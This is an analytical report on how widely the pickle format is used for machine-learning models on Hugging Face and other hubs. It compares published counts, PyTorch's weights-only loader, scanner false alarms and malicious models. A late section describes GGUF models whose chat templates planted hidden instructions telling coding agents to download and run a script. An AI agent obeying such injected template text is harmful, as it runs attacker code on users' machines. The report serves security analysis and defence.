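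Old files also keep pickle in use. One pyannote model refers to a class that the library no longer needs, and the library's developers have kept an empty version of the class so that models from earlier releases can still load. Casey and colleagues (2024) also give backward compatibility as a reason to keep using PyTorch's save function. A library can start saving new models in safetensors at any time, but if it stops reading pickle, its users can no longer load older models that nobody has converted.

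### scikit-learn and XGBoost

A trained scikit-learn model often consists of more than arrays. A decision tree has branches and thresholds as well as settings, and the library keeps them all in one Python object, called an estimator. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared how five widely used machine-learning libraries save models. For scikit-learn, the official documentation describes three approaches:

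- Pickle, joblib and cloudpickle save the estimator as it is.
- skops describes the estimator in JSON, but anyone who loads the file has to review and approve the types that skops does not already trust.
- ONNX reduces the model to a fixed set of operations. The original object is lost, many kinds of scikit-learn model have no converter, and scikit-learn recommends the format only for running a finished model.

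Both alternatives to pickle therefore demand extra work or give something up.

XGBoost, another library that builds models from decision trees, usually doesn't need pickle. Its models all have the same basic structure, so the library supplies the code and the file needs to contain only the data, in JSON or a binary version of it. But the JSON file omits some training settings, such as the maximum depth of the trees. XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for developers who need those settings to continue training.

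scikit-learn barely affects the totals for Hugging Face, even though more people use it than PyTorch. A 2024 survey of Python developers by the software company JetBrains, which Digregorio and colleagues cite, put usage at 67% for scikit-learn and 60% for PyTorch. Yet in the Hugging Face counts of March and July 2024, joblib and plain pickle files were far rarer than PyTorch files. Most scikit-learn models evidently never reach the hub.

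### NeMo archives and recent releases

NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, used for speech and other models, packs each model into a `.nemo` archive that contains a pickle-based checkpoint. The NeMo function that Qin and colleagues list for opening these files reads a configuration and a "state dict", PyTorch's name for a table of weights. The weights are therefore already separate from the model's structure, so safetensors could store them. NeMo still uses pickle because its loader looks for a PyTorch checkpoint in the archive.

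Neither Kellas and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues counted `.nemo` files as pickle, so a speech model in this format counted toward their pickle shares only if its repository also had a pickle file in another format. Those shares may understate how far speech models lag behind other models in moving away from pickle.

There is even less evidence about the best-known recent publishers. Qin and colleagues mention one popular pickle file each from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, but they do not name the models or explain why these publishers used pickle.

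The hub's scan labels OpenAI's file "safe", so it could hold ordinary weights or be a small side file. The most popular file labeled "unsafe" has 0.6 million downloads a month and belongs to BoltzGen, a model that designs proteins. That file must import at least one function that the hub flags as dangerous, which suggests that it stores more than arrays, although the team found nothing malicious in it either. Four files are too few to compare publishers, and the study gives no totals for OpenAI, NVIDIA or IBM.

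### Did speed or safety change the other models?

Many leading models now come in safetensors by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a paper on encrypting model files. Besides being safer, the format lets a program load only the arrays it needs, which greatly reduces peak memory use for large language models. If eight processors share a 140-gigabyte model equally, each can read only its own 17.5 gigabytes. The developer of a 10-megabyte detector gains almost nothing from partial loading, which may help explain why small models have been slower to switch to safetensors.

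GGUF became popular because it suits quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025), a comparison of hardware for running such models, illustrates the usual process. The researchers downloaded models in safetensors from Hugging Face, then converted them to GGUF to run them on ordinary processors and graphics cards with the program llama.cpp. People who do this want a model that fits on their computer, and they get a data-only file whether or not they care about security.

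The evidence on image-generation models is only anecdotal. Casey and colleagues' 2025 study of developers' discussions found frequent questions about safetensors files for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, and for LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small number of additional weights. They infer from this that popular models use the format, but they did not count the models. The participant who recommended safetensors for an image-generation program considered faster loading, more than "precaution", to be the point of the format. People who use such programs often switch between models, so they notice loading times.

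Other developers in the same discussions worried about pickle's security, and one expected the industry to adopt safetensors for that reason. The study does not report how many people gave each reason. The new default in transformers probably mattered more than arguments about safety or speed, because it gave developers of language models the safer format whether or not they considered either. The default had no effect on libraries such as ultralytics and flair, which save models in their own ways.

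### Other hubs

The studies that count pickle files cover only Hugging Face, not Civitai, ModelScope, Kaggle, OpenCSG or Ollama. Those hubs' operators or users may have published format counts elsewhere.

The gap matters less than it would if models were spread evenly across hubs. Zhao and colleagues listed the 15 most popular hubs on 6 July 2024. Hugging Face had 752,269 models, and the other 14 had 89,529, or 10.6% of the total. Including those 14 hubs could have changed a combined pickle share by at most 11 percentage points, whatever formats they used. However, the list does not include Civitai or Ollama.

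Some hubs have a standard format that isn't based on pickle. Digregorio and colleagues report that TensorFlow Hub relies on SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, and that Keras Hub distributes `.keras` files, which describe a model's structure in JSON. The ONNX Model Zoo was a collection of models in the ONNX format, with 1,720 models in 2024. It has since closed, and Hugging Face hosts an archive of it.

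Ollama, a program for running language models locally, has a library of models to download. Pickle is probably rare there because the program supports GGUF. Civitai specialises in image-generation models and labels files as pickle or safetensors, so its operators could publish a count without inspecting any files.

General-purpose hubs are harder to predict. Kaggle, a data-science platform with 5,932 models in July 2024, has no standard format. It took over TensorFlow Hub's models in 2023, so at least one large group of its models is not pickle. OpenCSG distributes its 26,187 models through Git, which can store any type of file.

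ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the hub most likely to resemble Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues write that it imitates Hugging Face's design and has a similar variety of formats, but they give no figures for those formats. They put its size at 80,000 models in 2025, about 4% of Hugging Face's total. A year earlier, Zhao and colleagues had counted only 5,749.

On PyTorch Hub, the format of the weights matters less for safety. The hub is a list of GitHub projects, with 52 models in July 2024. When a user loads a model, PyTorch downloads the project and runs its Python code. Loading the model would still run a stranger's code even if the developer replaced every pickle file with safetensors.

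## Why do published shares run from under 10% to about 80%?

The published shares differ mainly because researchers counted different things in different groups of repositories. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* (2023), by Ryan Fetterman, reports the highest share, 83.5% of files on all of Hugging Face in March 2023. The lowest, 9.3%, is a share of popular repositories created since July 2025. Developers did move away from pickle between those dates, but the difference between the two figures does not measure how far.

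### Six studies side by side

A study's sampling frame is the list of repositories it draws its data from. The table compares the sampling frames and methods of six studies. The 59% for Ohayon and colleagues is calculated from their two upload totals.

| Study | Date of data | Sampling frame | Unit | Identified by | Counted as pickle or unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Splunk | March 2023 | whole hub, including datasets | file | file name | PyTorch and pickle files | 83.5% |
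| Casey and colleagues | March 2024 | 4,023 most downloaded repositories | file | file name, then first bytes | everything except safetensors | 59% |
| Zhao and colleagues | July 2024 | all accessible repositories | format entry | file name | PyTorch and other pickle variants | 55% |
| Kellas and colleagues | March 2025 | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | repository | file name | any pickle file | 44.9% |
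| Ohayon and colleagues | two quarters, probably in 2025 | not stated | uploaded file | not stated | pickle, compared only with safetensors | 59% |
| Qin and colleagues | probably mid-2026 | 10,023 repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026, with over 1,000 monthly downloads | repository | file name, hub scan, trial load | any pickle file | 9.3% |

The two figures of 59% match only by coincidence, because the studies compared different sets of formats.

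The March 2025 data alone cover most of the published range, from 19.1% of downloads when counting only pickle-only repositories to 80.5% when counting every repository with any pickle.

Three of the other studies also published enough detail to count the same data in two ways:

| Data | One way of counting | Share | Another way | Share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| March 2023 | files with the listed endings | 83.5% | repositories | 60% |
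| March 2024 | files in any format except safetensors | 59% | files in the pickle family | 38% |
| July 2024 | non-empty repositories | 58.6–63.3% | all accessible repositories | 47.6–51.4% |

These choices change the share by between 11 and 24 percentage points, without any developer saving a model differently.

### The whole hub and its popular part

Only the March 2023 and July 2024 counts cover the whole hub, and they are roughly comparable when both use repositories as the unit. In March 2023, Splunk found PyTorch or pickle files in 89,354 of about 148,000 public models and datasets, or 60%. In July 2024, about half of all accessible model repositories contained pickle. Both totals include empty repositories.

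The share among models probably fell by more than these figures suggest, because datasets, which are less likely to contain model files, lowered the earlier share. If a fifth of the 148,000 were datasets and none of them held pickle, the share among models would have been 75% in March 2023. Even though the share fell, the number of repositories with pickle nearly quadrupled over the same period, to at least 335,893.

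Popular repositories had a lower share, 44.9%, in March 2025, but popularity may not be the reason, since that measurement came eight months after the whole-hub count. Kellas and colleagues also took a measurement in August 2024, only weeks after the whole-hub count, and have published their survey data. Comparing the August measurement with the whole-hub count would isolate the effect of popularity much better.

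Researchers also define popularity differently. Casey and colleagues took 4,023 repositories from the top of the download ranking. That was 0.7% of the hub in March 2024, but the same number would have been only 0.15% in February 2026. A fixed number covers a smaller share of the hub as it grows, while a fixed threshold of 1,000 downloads includes more repositories as traffic increases.

Wu and colleagues required at least two likes, which removed 93% of the repositories that had passed their filters for age and size. Among the 66,909 that remained, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was only 0.36, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. A list of the most liked models would therefore differ considerably from a list of the most downloaded ones, and the share using pickle might differ too.

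### Empty, gated and deleted repositories

Including or excluding empty repositories changes a share measured across the whole hub by about 11 points, but it hardly affects one measured among popular repositories. If the groups in the published chart do not overlap, about 3.9% of popular repositories in March 2025 had only other formats or no model files. Excluding all of these would raise the pickle share from 44.9% to 46.7%.

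The effect of gated repositories is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues' final filter, for broken and restricted repositories, removed none of the 66,909. This is surprising because 7% of the hub's models had restricted access in July 2024. An earlier filter may have removed the restricted repositories, or the final one may have failed to recognise them.

Deleted repositories are missing from every count, so a count of models created in a past year covers only those their owners have kept online. Of the 252 models that Kellas and colleagues used to test their loading tool, two disappeared from Hugging Face before the team recorded which version it used. Nobody has measured whether owners delete pickle models more often than other models.

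The share in a single snapshot also depends on when researchers take it, because a repository can drop out of a popular group from one month to the next without any change to its files.

### Adding the newer models to the older ones

A stock is everything on the hub, or in some part of it, at a given date. A cohort is what users created in a given period. The 44.9% describes a stock of popular repositories of all ages, and the 9.3% describes a cohort from a single year. The two groups can be added together:

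- Of the 16,661 repositories from March 2025, 44.9% contained pickle, which is about 7,481.
- Of the 10,023 newer repositories, 929 contained pickle.
- Together, 8,410 of 26,684 repositories contained pickle, or 31.5%.

If every older repository stayed popular and kept its pickle files, the share among popular repositories fell by about 13 points, from 44.9% to 31.5%. The two published figures differ by 36 points.

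The assumptions behind this result are not all realistic, since some older models have certainly dropped below 1,000 monthly downloads. If half of the older models did, regardless of format, the combined share would be 25.4%. It would be even lower if pickle models lost users faster than others.

The assumption that owners kept their pickle files is safer, since those who used Hugging Face's conversion tool almost never deleted the old file.

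The calculation also leaves out repositories created between the March 2025 measurement and 1 July 2025. If that gap is about three months, and models became popular at the same monthly rate as in the following year, about 2,500 popular models are missing. The combined share would be 29.6% if 9.3% of them contained pickle, and 32.7% if 44.9% did. Older models that first reached 1,000 monthly downloads after March 2025 are missing too. Their number is unknown, but including them would probably raise the share.

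Differences in how the two teams identified pickle are unlikely to explain the gap. Qin and colleagues started from a longer list of file extensions than Kellas and colleagues, so they should have found more repositories with pickle.

For the whole popular group to have a share of 9.3%, the share among the surviving older repositories would also have to be about 9.3%. The group's share changes slowly when few repositories leave. If another 10,023 repositories with the same 9.3% share joined each year and none left, the combined share would be 25.5% after one more year and 22.0% after two.

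A fair test of whether developers changed their habits would compare models created in different periods. The March 2025 group includes models from 2024 and early 2025, and the share among those may already have been far below 44.9%. Sorting the group by creation date would show whether it was. According to Casey and colleagues, Hugging Face recorded creation dates only from 2 March 2022 and gave all older models that date. This is early enough to separate models created before safetensors was released in September 2022 from those created after.

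### The claim of 98% confidence

Casey and colleagues selected 4,023 repositories because examining all 555,755 would have required too much computing. They write that this sample size gives 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error. A reader would take this to mean that the share for all of Hugging Face is very probably between 57% and 61%.

The standard formula for the margin of error of a share is

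margin = z × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the sample size, p is the share, and z is about 2.33 for 98% confidence. The margin is largest when p is 0.5, where a sample of 4,023 gives 1.8 percentage points. About 3,400 repositories would have been enough for a margin of 2 points, so the arithmetic is sound.

But the formula applies only to a random sample, in which every repository has the same chance of selection. The margin describes how much the result would vary by luck across many such samples. Selecting repositories by download rank gives the same 4,023 every time from the same data. The other 551,732 repositories, 99.3% of the hub, had no chance of selection.

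Downloads were related to format in the March 2025 data. Repositories with any pickle averaged 1.8 times as many downloads as the popular group as a whole, so a list of the most downloaded models can have a very different mix of formats from the rest of the hub.

A second problem is that the sample consists of repositories, but the 59% is a share of the 22,834 model files in them. Files in the same repository often have the same format, especially when they are parts of one model, so they are not independent observations. Even if the repositories had been chosen at random, the simple formula would not give the right margin of error for a share of files.

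The 59% needs no margin of error for the 4,023 repositories themselves, because the team counted every file that its rules recognised. But these repositories are a small group, and the margin-of-error formula cannot extend the result to the whole hub. The team did use a random sample in another part of the study, where it checked 383 models by hand to see whether its detection tool had missed any malicious ones.

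### How 83.5% of files became 80% of models

Applegate and Kellas write that, according to one study, 80% of models in the "open model ecosystem" were based on pickle in 2023. The study they cite is Splunk's, which includes the search that produced the figure. The search covered ten file-name patterns and found these files:

| File type | Files |
|---|---:|
| PyTorch (`.pt`, `.bin`) | 218,886 |
| Pickle (`.pkl`, `.pickle`) | 29,289 |
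| ONNX | 18,091 |
| YAML (`.yaml`, `.yml`) | 11,805 |
| Checkpoint (`.ckpt`) | 8,275 |
| HDF5 (`.h5`) | 6,840 |
| TensorFlow (`.pb`) | 2,224 |

The first two rows add up to 248,175 of 295,410 files, or 84.0%, close to the published 83.5%. The study does not explain the small difference. Without the files in YAML, a text format developers mostly use for settings, the share would be 87.5%.

The ten patterns do not include safetensors, although the format was already six months old. This probably made little difference at the time. Casey and colleagues found records of 8,333 requests from Hugging Face's conversion tool before April 2023. If every request had added a safetensors file, the share would have fallen only from 84.0% to 81.7%, though developers may also have uploaded such files themselves. The omission would matter far more today, because the same search would miss almost the entire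 move to safetensors and GGUF, and pickle could still appear to dominate.

Splunk itself presented the share of files as a share of models. It describes the 83.5% as a share of "all models" in the text, and writes of more than 80% of "evaluated" models in the introduction. The later citation drops the word "evaluated". Directly after the 83.5%, Splunk also reports the number of repositories with pickle, which gives a much lower share of 60%.

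### Other figures that changed in citation

Kellas and colleagues cite 41% as an earlier estimate for pickle, but that figure is almost certainly the share of files in safetensors format in the 2024 count by Casey and colleagues. No obvious definition of pickle gives 41%. The pickle family made up 38% of the files, or 40% with HDF5 included.

The figure of 1.5 million pickle-based models that Ohayon and colleagues report is probably the total number of models on the hub. If it were right, pickle-based models would make up 68% of the hub even using the larger of the two hub sizes in their paper.

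Ohayon and colleagues make a similar error in the same paper when they write that PyTorch's restricted loader prevents 15% of files on Hugging Face from loading. In their source, a study by Kellas and colleagues, 15% is the share of popular pickle-only repositories in which the loader would reject at least one pickle file. Pickle-only repositories exclude every model with a safetensors copy, and a repository with one rejected file and nine acceptable ones counts in full.

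The newest study could lead to a similar mistake. Qin and colleagues call each pickle file a "Pickle-based PTM", short for pre-trained model, and report 9,544 of them in 10,023 repositories. A reader who assumes one model per repository might conclude that 95% of popular new models use pickle, about ten times the true share of repositories that use it.

### What a count must state

Two counts show a change over time only if they differ in date and in nothing else that matters. To let readers check this, a published count should state:

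- **Date:** when the researchers collected the data, and when the repositories were created if the count covers a cohort.
- **Frame:** the rule for choosing repositories, the exact measure of popularity, and how many empty, gated or unreachable repositories each step removed.
- **Unit:** whether the share refers to files, format entries, repositories or downloads, with the numerator and denominator in the same unit.
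- **Identification:** the full list of file endings and any further checks.
- **Definition:** which formats count as unsafe, with a separate total for the pickle family.
- **Side files:** whether a settings file is enough to include a repository, and how many repositories have model weights only in pickle.

None of the six studies provides all of this. Qin and colleagues come close, but they give neither the date of their download figures nor a pickle-only share. Kellas and colleagues give two different values for the pickle-only share. If a study listed its repositories and their file names, other researchers could apply their own definitions to the same data.

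## How much of the measured pickle could harm someone who loads it?

Very little of the pickle on Hugging Face appears to be malicious. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found 76 malicious pickle models, about one for every 4,400 to 4,800 repositories with pickle. By default, current versions of PyTorch block the functions that such files normally depend on. But some legitimate models also need blocked functions, so people load them with the protection relaxed or switched off. Kellas and colleagues found such models in 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they tested.

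### Which file the loader opens

When a repository has both pickle and safetensors files, hidden code in the pickle file can run only if a program opens that file. The main loading function in the transformers library, `from_pretrained`, still uses the safetensors weights if they are available, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the current version. Someone who loads a model this way normally doesn't open the pickle file. In March 2025, repositories with both formats received 61.4% of the downloads of popular models, so the preference for safetensors removes much of the apparent danger.

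The preference does not apply to every way of loading a model. PyTorch's own loading function opens whatever file the programmer names, and other libraries have their own rules.

Side files are another exception, because anyone who resumes training from a downloaded checkpoint has to load them. On older versions of PyTorch, the flaw in how the Trainer loaded its random-number file put these users at risk even if the model's weights were in safetensors.

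If a repository has only pickle weights, `from_pretrained` loads them in PyTorch's weights-only mode by default, according to Hugging Face's *Models* reference page.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Weights-only mode is PyTorch's restricted loader. If a file names a function outside its approved list, loading stops with an error before the function runs. A file that would run an operating system command therefore fails to load.

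PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13, in late 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves. From version 2.4 on, PyTorch warned that the default would change. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice of the new default, cites an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large computing clusters as an example of pickle's danger. The change took effect for ordinary users with version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues wrongly date that version to November 2024. Their last measurement, in March 2025, was only about two months after the release, so many of the downloads they counted probably went to computers that still had the old default.

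Security researchers have since found two serious flaws in the mode. The earlier one, which affected PyTorch versions before 2.6, let an attacker bypass the restriction and run code. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. vLLM's developers had relied on the mode to fix a vulnerability in vLLM, a program for running language models. They later warned that the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6, according to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*. A standard installation of vLLM had come with PyTorch 2.5.1.

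The later flaw affects all versions before 2.10. A specially made file can corrupt the computer's memory and might run code even in weights-only mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated 27 January and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. PyTorch (2026) had already announced the release of the corrected version on 21 January, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. One of them is version 1.13.1, which does not use weights-only mode by default.

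Exploiting such a flaw probably takes much more skill than naming a forbidden function in a pickle file, so even an imperfect version of the mode should stop the simplest attacks.

### Legitimate models that the mode refuses

To find out how many ordinary models work in weights-only mode, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their survey. They used fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, to list the functions and classes in each pickle file without running it, then compared the results with PyTorch's list of approved ones. They could not download or analyse the files from 74 repositories, which left 1,426.

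In 219 of these repositories (15.4%), at least one file needed a function or class outside the approved list. Altogether, the files used 36 different functions and classes that the mode blocks. Even if all 74 missing repositories had contained such a file, the share would have been 19.5%. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study, about a fifth of the downloads of all popular pickle-only repositories.

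Weights-only mode can refuse legitimate files, so a refusal does not mean that a file is suspicious. In 1,207 repositories, the legitimate files all load in this mode, and if an attacker replaced one with a file that called a forbidden function, loading would fail. In the other 219, the mode refuses at least one legitimate file. This matters because anyone who needs that file has to approve the extra functions or switch the mode off. PyTorch lets users approve functions one by one, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe.

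Some libraries turn off weights-only mode for their users. Flair's loading function, for example, does this so that its models load without extra steps. A user who follows the instructions for `ner-english-fast` may not know this. If an attacker published a hostile file as a Flair model, the same function would run it.

Hugging Face's scan flags some of this model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by reviewing its operations by hand and checking flair's source code to see whether those operations were expected. Few users could do this for every model they download.

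A less drastic solution would be a separate approved list for each library. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates these lists by analysing a library's source code. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, compared with about 62% for PyTorch's mode. It also blocked all 84 malicious models, some of which the team had made for the tests. PickleBall still refused 51 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 YOLO object detectors tested, so users could still be tempted to switch protection off.

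### How many files are malicious?

The results of large scans differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because "unsafe" and "malicious" do not mean the same thing:

| Source of the result | What it covers | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | 91 malicious models | 0.013% |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with "unsafe/suspicious" issues | 3.7% |
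| Hugging Face's scan, in the data of Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 8,859 pickle files | 21 files labelled "unsafe" | 0.2% |

Zhao and colleagues started with functions that could be dangerous, traced what the code around them did, and had experienced researchers review the results. They found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle and 15 used Keras. Some were demonstrations by security researchers that did no direct harm, so fewer than 91 were real attacks.

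It is not always clear whether a model is a demonstration or an attack. One account, star23, published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings against downloading them. But when someone loaded one, it connected to an outside server and gave whoever ran that server control of the computer.

The count of 91 also covers only models that were still online and that the team's tool could recognise, so it excludes hostile models that Hugging Face or their owners had already deleted. The largest shares of the malicious models and dataset scripts that the team found dated from the first two quarters of 2024, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of increasing attacks. But the hub was also growing quickly, and there had been more time for older malicious files to be removed, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

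Protect AI reports 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. The company treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. The 51,700 is therefore a count of models that need a closer look, not of attacks. The company also checks formats outside the pickle family, such as Keras and TensorFlow. It is unclear whether "models" means repositories or model versions. If it means versions, the 51,700 are 1.2% of the 4.47 million that the company scanned.

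### False alarms

Most scanners judge a pickle file by the names of the functions it imports. This causes false alarms because legitimate models and attacks can use the same function. The clearest case is `getattr`, which adapted YOLO detectors use. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in model files and no sign that any was malicious. The other suspicious functions they list for pickle files, including those that execute text as code or run system commands, appeared only 78 times in total. A scanner that flagged all of these uses would raise about fifty times as many alarms as one that ignored `getattr`.

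In the newest data, 21 files were labelled "unsafe", most of them such detectors. Qin and colleagues read the instructions in every one and found nothing malicious, so all 21 labels were false alarms.

The team also inspected 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result, and these were harmless too. The team ran picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, on all 706 harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177 (25%). Fickling flagged nearly all the files it could scan, because its default list approves only a few built-in functions.

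The 25% is not the false-alarm rate for the whole hub. The 706 files were the 21 that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe" and others for which its scan had given no valid result. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, the hub labelled 34% "caution". The team did not report manually checking those files or the ones labelled "safe", so some could have been malicious.

False alarms can end up in research data too. Qin and colleagues reused a collection of malicious models from Kellas and colleagues but removed one, a tweet sentiment model. After reading its instructions and running it in isolation, they concluded it was harmless.

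JFrog, a security company, advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. This is JFrog's claim about its own product, but it fits the evidence that false alarms are common.

Scanners can also miss hostile files, and Hugging Face warns that its own pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof".

### Malicious models without pickle

A model can be dangerous even if its weights are in a data-only format. Düzgün found five repositories with malicious GGUF models in the November 2026 scan of the whole hub, and none of the five relied on pickle.

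Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. After the weights, each file contained a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything after the weights, so loading the file did not start the trojan. On 26 November, someone changed the models' chat templates so that each reply would begin with a command to start the trojan. The attack then worked only if the user ran the command.

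The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted coding agents, AI programs that can run commands on a user's computer. When the user typed a certain common phrase, the chat template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. This method could also be used with safetensors models, which can come with a chat template in a separate file. The hidden trojan depends on GGUF, because the safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes after the weights.

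The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 for the two from Mir2k, according to ThreatRoundup. The number of people affected was probably much lower, although Düzgün calls these downloads "victims" in the title of the post. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the template with instructions for users to start it.

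Five of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files were found to be malicious, or about one in 45,000. That is roughly a tenth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found for pickle, but the measurements differ too much in date and method for a close comparison. The pickle total includes researchers' demonstrations, and the GGUF scan covered other kinds of attack.

Attackers can also use the Python code that comes with some models, which transformers runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The diffusers library for image generation has a similar safeguard, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that three flaws let a malicious repository bypass it and run code on any computer that loaded the model. Converting the weights to safetensors does not remove this code.

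### Standing exposure or overstated risk?

A large pickle share probably overstates the danger. Scans have found very few hostile files, and many of their alarms are false. Most downloads of repositories with pickle go to those that also have safetensors, which the transformers library loads in preference to pickle. When a repository has only pickle, weights-only mode accepts most legitimate models and blocks the usual attacks.

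However, these facts describe only the files that researchers examined, and an owner can replace a file at any time. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a leaked access token to upload files from a trusted account, or could register a respected organisation's abandoned name. The 219 repositories with files that weights-only mode refuses averaged about 12,000 downloads a day each, though a few very popular models probably raise that average. If someone replaced a file in one of these repositories with a hostile version, many programs could download it before anyone noticed. Users can protect themselves by always loading the same version of a repository, which Hugging Face recommends for models that come with their own code.

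In the March 2025 data, repositories with any pickle received 80.5% of the downloads of popular models, pickle-only repositories received 19.1%, and the 219 repositories received about 4%. For someone with up-to-date software who loads models through transformers or a library with similar defaults, the 4% is a better guide than the 80.5% to the exposure that remains after the usual protections. It is approximate because it leaves out less popular repositories and includes some in which only a side file may fail to load.

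The 19.1% figure is more relevant for someone who loads pickle directly with PyTorch 2.5 or older, because the default loader in those versions would run the code in a hostile file from any of these repositories. The share could be higher if their software also chose the pickle copy in repositories with both formats.
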